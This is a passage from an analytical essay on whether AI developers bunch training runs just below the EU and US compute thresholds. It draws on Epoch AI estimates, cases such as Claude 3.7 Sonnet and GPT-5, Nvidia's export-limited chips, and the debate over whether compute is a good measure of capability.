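where c\* is the preferred amount of compute and c the amount used. This is the loss formula from the notch model, with the training bill in place of the constant k. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates put the bill at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. The compliance costs in the table are assumptions.

| Cost of complying | Runs that would stop at 10^25 | Runs that would stop at 10^26 |
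|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Up to 13% above | Up to 4% above |
| $140,000 | Up to 22% above | Up to 7% above |
| $500,000 | Up to 46% above | Up to 13% above |
| $1.4 million | Up to 88% above | Up to 22% above |

The formula overstates the widest ranges, because a run far above the cutoff also costs more. Even so, developers seem to have a real incentive to stay below the EU cutoff. A compliance cost of $140,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year, would be enough to keep a run planned at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP below it. Evaluating a model for systemic risk and securing it against theft could easily cost more than that.

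The incentive to stay below the cutoff also grows if the cutoff stays fixed. AI chip performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If rental prices follow, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million would cost $3.5 million 1.7 years later. The same $140,000 compliance cost would then lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to 33 percent above the cutoff.

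Other considerations weaken the incentive to stay below a cutoff. A developer that is short of chips may value them well above the rental price, which makes a shortfall in compute more costly. Compliance also costs little for a company that already does most of what the law requires. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and noted that the law's requirements largely matched the company's existing practices. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26, so keeping its next model below the threshold would save it little beyond the report due at each new frontier release.

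Even if developers did respond over a range of 22 percent, their reports to the European Commission might not show it. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so an honest estimate for any run in the 22 percent range could fall on either side of 10^25.

### Why the leaders have the least reason to stop

For the companies training the largest models, a 22 percent range is a short stretch of time. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's main projection, the frontier crosses it in about seven weeks:

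ln(1.22) / ln(4.6) = 0.13 years

In November 2026, Epoch AI still reported that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier would cross the range in a little over six weeks. The largest known runs have grown more slowly lately, but even if compute only doubled each year, the frontier would cross the range in 15 weeks.

A leading developer could keep one model just under the cutoff and lose a few weeks of progress. If it kept every later model under the same cutoff, it would fall further behind each year. After one year of 4.6-fold growth, its preferred training run would use 4.6 times the compute the cutoff allows. For the 10^26 cutoff, the formula puts the loss at that point at over $80 million, more than most compliance programs cost.

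A fast-growing company would also gain little by staying just below the revenue threshold in the state laws. A company whose revenue doubles each year passes through a 22 percent range in 15 weeks, and turning customers away to stay at $499 million would help only until the next calendar year's accounts.

Any bunching should come mainly from developers behind the frontier. Their budgets may stay near a cutoff for years, and they may have no safety team when they first reach it. Outsiders know the least about these developers. Epoch AI says its list of notable models covers small models less completely than large ones.

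### The record near 10^25

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison of the distribution of training compute before and after the EU set its cutoff. The table counts training runs within a factor of two of 10^25 FLOP. It splits them at March 2024 because developers had probably planned the earlier models without knowing the cutoff.

| Release date | Just below 10^25 | Just above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
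| By March 2024 | 2 | 7 |
| After March 2024 | 9 | 2 |

This looks very much like bunching. If a model's release date were unrelated to which side of the cutoff it fell on, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

But the developers of these models had almost nothing to avoid by staying below the cutoff, because the EU's duties will not apply to models this old until August 2027. Some developers may have wanted to prepare for later rules, but that seems a weak reason to use less compute in 2024.

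A likelier explanation is that the leading companies had moved on to larger runs while others were catching up. At least a dozen of the later models on Epoch AI's list used more than twice the cutoff. Meanwhile, a popular model size happens to land a little below the line. By the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses

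6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, both trained with just below 10^25 floating-point operations, have about 70 billion parameters each. Their developers would have needed to train them on around 23 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 cutoff.

The count above the cutoff is also incomplete. Epoch AI believes eight more models exceeded 10^25 but gives no compute figures for them. Developers released nearly all of these models after March 2024. If four of the eight used less than twice the cutoff, the second row would read nine and six, and the difference from the first row would no longer be statistically significant.

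Mistral AI, a French developer some way behind the frontier, did the opposite of what the prediction implies. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, released in February 2024, and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, released that July. If the first estimate is right, Mistral could have stayed below the 10^25 FLOP cutoff by using about 10 percent less compute than it had for Mistral Large, but it roughly doubled its compute instead. This is also weak evidence, because both estimates are low-precision and the duties were still a long way off.

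The list ends in mid-2025, just before the EU's duties began and a year before the Commission could impose fines, so it doesn't show how developers behave when crossing the cutoff has consequences. A longer list would help only if its estimates were much more accurate. Even the highest-graded estimates in Epoch AI's main database can be off by a factor of 3. Errors that large would spread a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP across both sides of the cutoff.

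### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the gap around 10^26

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is the obvious candidate for a model deliberately kept below the US cutoff. According to some later accounts, its training used just under 10^26 operations, which is what a developer avoiding the cutoff would aim for.

Anthropic's own statement was less specific. According to One Useful Thing, the company contacted Mollick after he wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told him that the model did not belong in the 10^26 FLOP class and that its training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This rules out a total above the cutoff but does not show that the model was close to it.

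Epoch AI estimated the compute from the cost, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Only the very top of the range is near the cutoff. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $24 million, which fits Anthropic's description, whereas 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $70 million. A developer that cut compute only as far as needed to avoid the rule would have used more than a third of the permitted amount.

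The dates do not fit well either. A month before the release, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained the 10^26 cutoff, and California did not enact SB 53 until September. Anthropic may have planned the run while the order was in force, but it told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Claude Opus 4, released in May, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it calls this estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

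No model on the list has a training-compute estimate between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. Avoidance could explain the gap just above the 10^26 cutoff but not the one just below it, where avoidance would have produced a cluster. The list has few models of this size, with only ten within a factor of three of 10^26 in either direction. If those ten were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the expected number in a 22 percent range above the cutoff would be 0.9. The Poisson formula then gives about a 40 percent chance of finding none, so a gap there is unsurprising whether or not any developer responded to the rule.

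### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU's duties began. OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor from that February. The timing might suggest an effect of regulation.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a technical and commercial explanation. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, as for post-training, which improves its behavior and skills. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to make models better at reasoning. With these methods, a developer could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once spent $2 million on post-training and $200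 million on pretraining can get the same performance after cutting pretraining to $20 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once OpenAI learned to use these methods at a larger scale.

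The size of the change also counts against a legal motive. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI could have stayed below the US threshold of 10^26 without using less compute for GPT-5, and no US law then attached duties to that threshold. To avoid the EU's duties, OpenAI would have had to keep GPT-5 below 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Instead, it had just signed the EU's code of practice, which includes commitments for models with systemic risk.

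Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but less of that spending went into the final training run of OpenAI's main model.

### Chips redesigned to stay below export limits

The closest documented case of bunching in AI concerns chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made a similarly modified version of its newer H100, called the H800.

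In October 2023, the department dropped the data-rate test and relied on total processing performance and performance relative to chip area, which made the A800 and H800 subject to the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance of 2,368, just below one of the new cutoffs, 2,400. In April 2025, the government began to require a license for the H20 as well, and a few months later it agreed to grant some licenses.

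Nvidia's response to the rule can be seen without fitting a curve. The A100 shows what the company would have sold without the rule, and the A800 differs from it mainly in the one specification that mattered legally. Outsiders have no such comparison for a training run, because they cannot observe the larger run that a developer decided against, and they often do not know how much compute the actual run used.

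Nvidia also had far more to lose than an AI developer does. It warned in August 2022 that new license requirements could affect about $400 million of its expected sales to China in a single quarter. An AI developer that crosses a compute cutoff can still sell its model, but has to pay for evaluations, reports and security. Nvidia could also spread the cost of redesigning a chip over many thousands of units, whereas a developer would have to give up compute separately for every model it kept below the cutoff.

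Nvidia's 2022 redesign was attractive because it lowered the data rate without reducing processing performance. Buyers who linked many chips together lost some performance, but much less than they would have lost with a slower processor. Developers have a similar incentive under compute cutoffs only if they can lower the official total without losing much of the capability that customers pay for.

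### Capability without counted compute

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability. Cohere's paper, which draws on a longer essay by Hooker, cites studies in which cleaner training data or further training after the main run improved a model with little extra compute. Changes to a model's basic design have produced large gains too, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. The paper also argues that risk depends on more than capability, including what the training data contained and where people use the model.

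One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse on a public leaderboard than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the point because it uses parameter counts instead of training compute, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more data per parameter. Falcon's training compute, estimated at six operations per parameter per training token, was about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B. Falcon is therefore about 22 times larger but used about five times the compute. The example still supports Hooker's objection, because the model trained with less compute did better.

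Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter can be crude, because tests of the model's capabilities then determine what the developer has to do. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the downside is an unnecessary evaluation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents the same view and adds that legislators need a way to update the cutoff.

That reply deals better with harmless models above the line than with dangerous ones below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. Over the three years since negotiators agreed on the EU cutoff, this comes to four doublings, or a factor of 16. A developer could then match a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023 with about

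10^25 / 16 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

in December 2026. The EU's cutoff now exempts many models that are probably as capable as the ones its authors meant to catch.

The two sides propose fairly similar remedies. Cohere also suggests cutoffs that change over time, clearer rules for measuring compute, and criteria besides compute. The sides disagree more about whether dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If they do, a cutoff near the frontier catches them early, and society has some time to prepare defenses before smaller models catch up. Recent experience is mixed. Grok 4 was trained with a record amount of compute, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the better training methods its rivals had found.

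Those methods come from experiments, most of which don't count toward a model's official compute total. After an earlier study of OpenAI, Epoch AI looked at three more cases and found that, in each, most spending on research and development compute went to something other than the final training runs of released models. A developer that spends heavily on experiments can get a better model at the same recorded total. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to training compute.

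All this reduces the value a developer loses by keeping a run below the cutoff. If better methods let a developer recover three-quarters of that loss, the constant k in the notch formula falls to a quarter of its former value. A compliance cost that previously led developers to shrink runs planned at up to 22 percent above the cutoff would then lead them to shrink runs planned at up to 49 percent above it.

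Efficient training methods make bunching harder to recognize, because developers adopt them to save money and time whether or not a rule applies, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. Efficiency alone should lower training compute at every scale. Avoidance would leave a surplus of models just below the legal thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and a shortage just above, with no similar break at 3 × 10^25 or any other size without a legal threshold.
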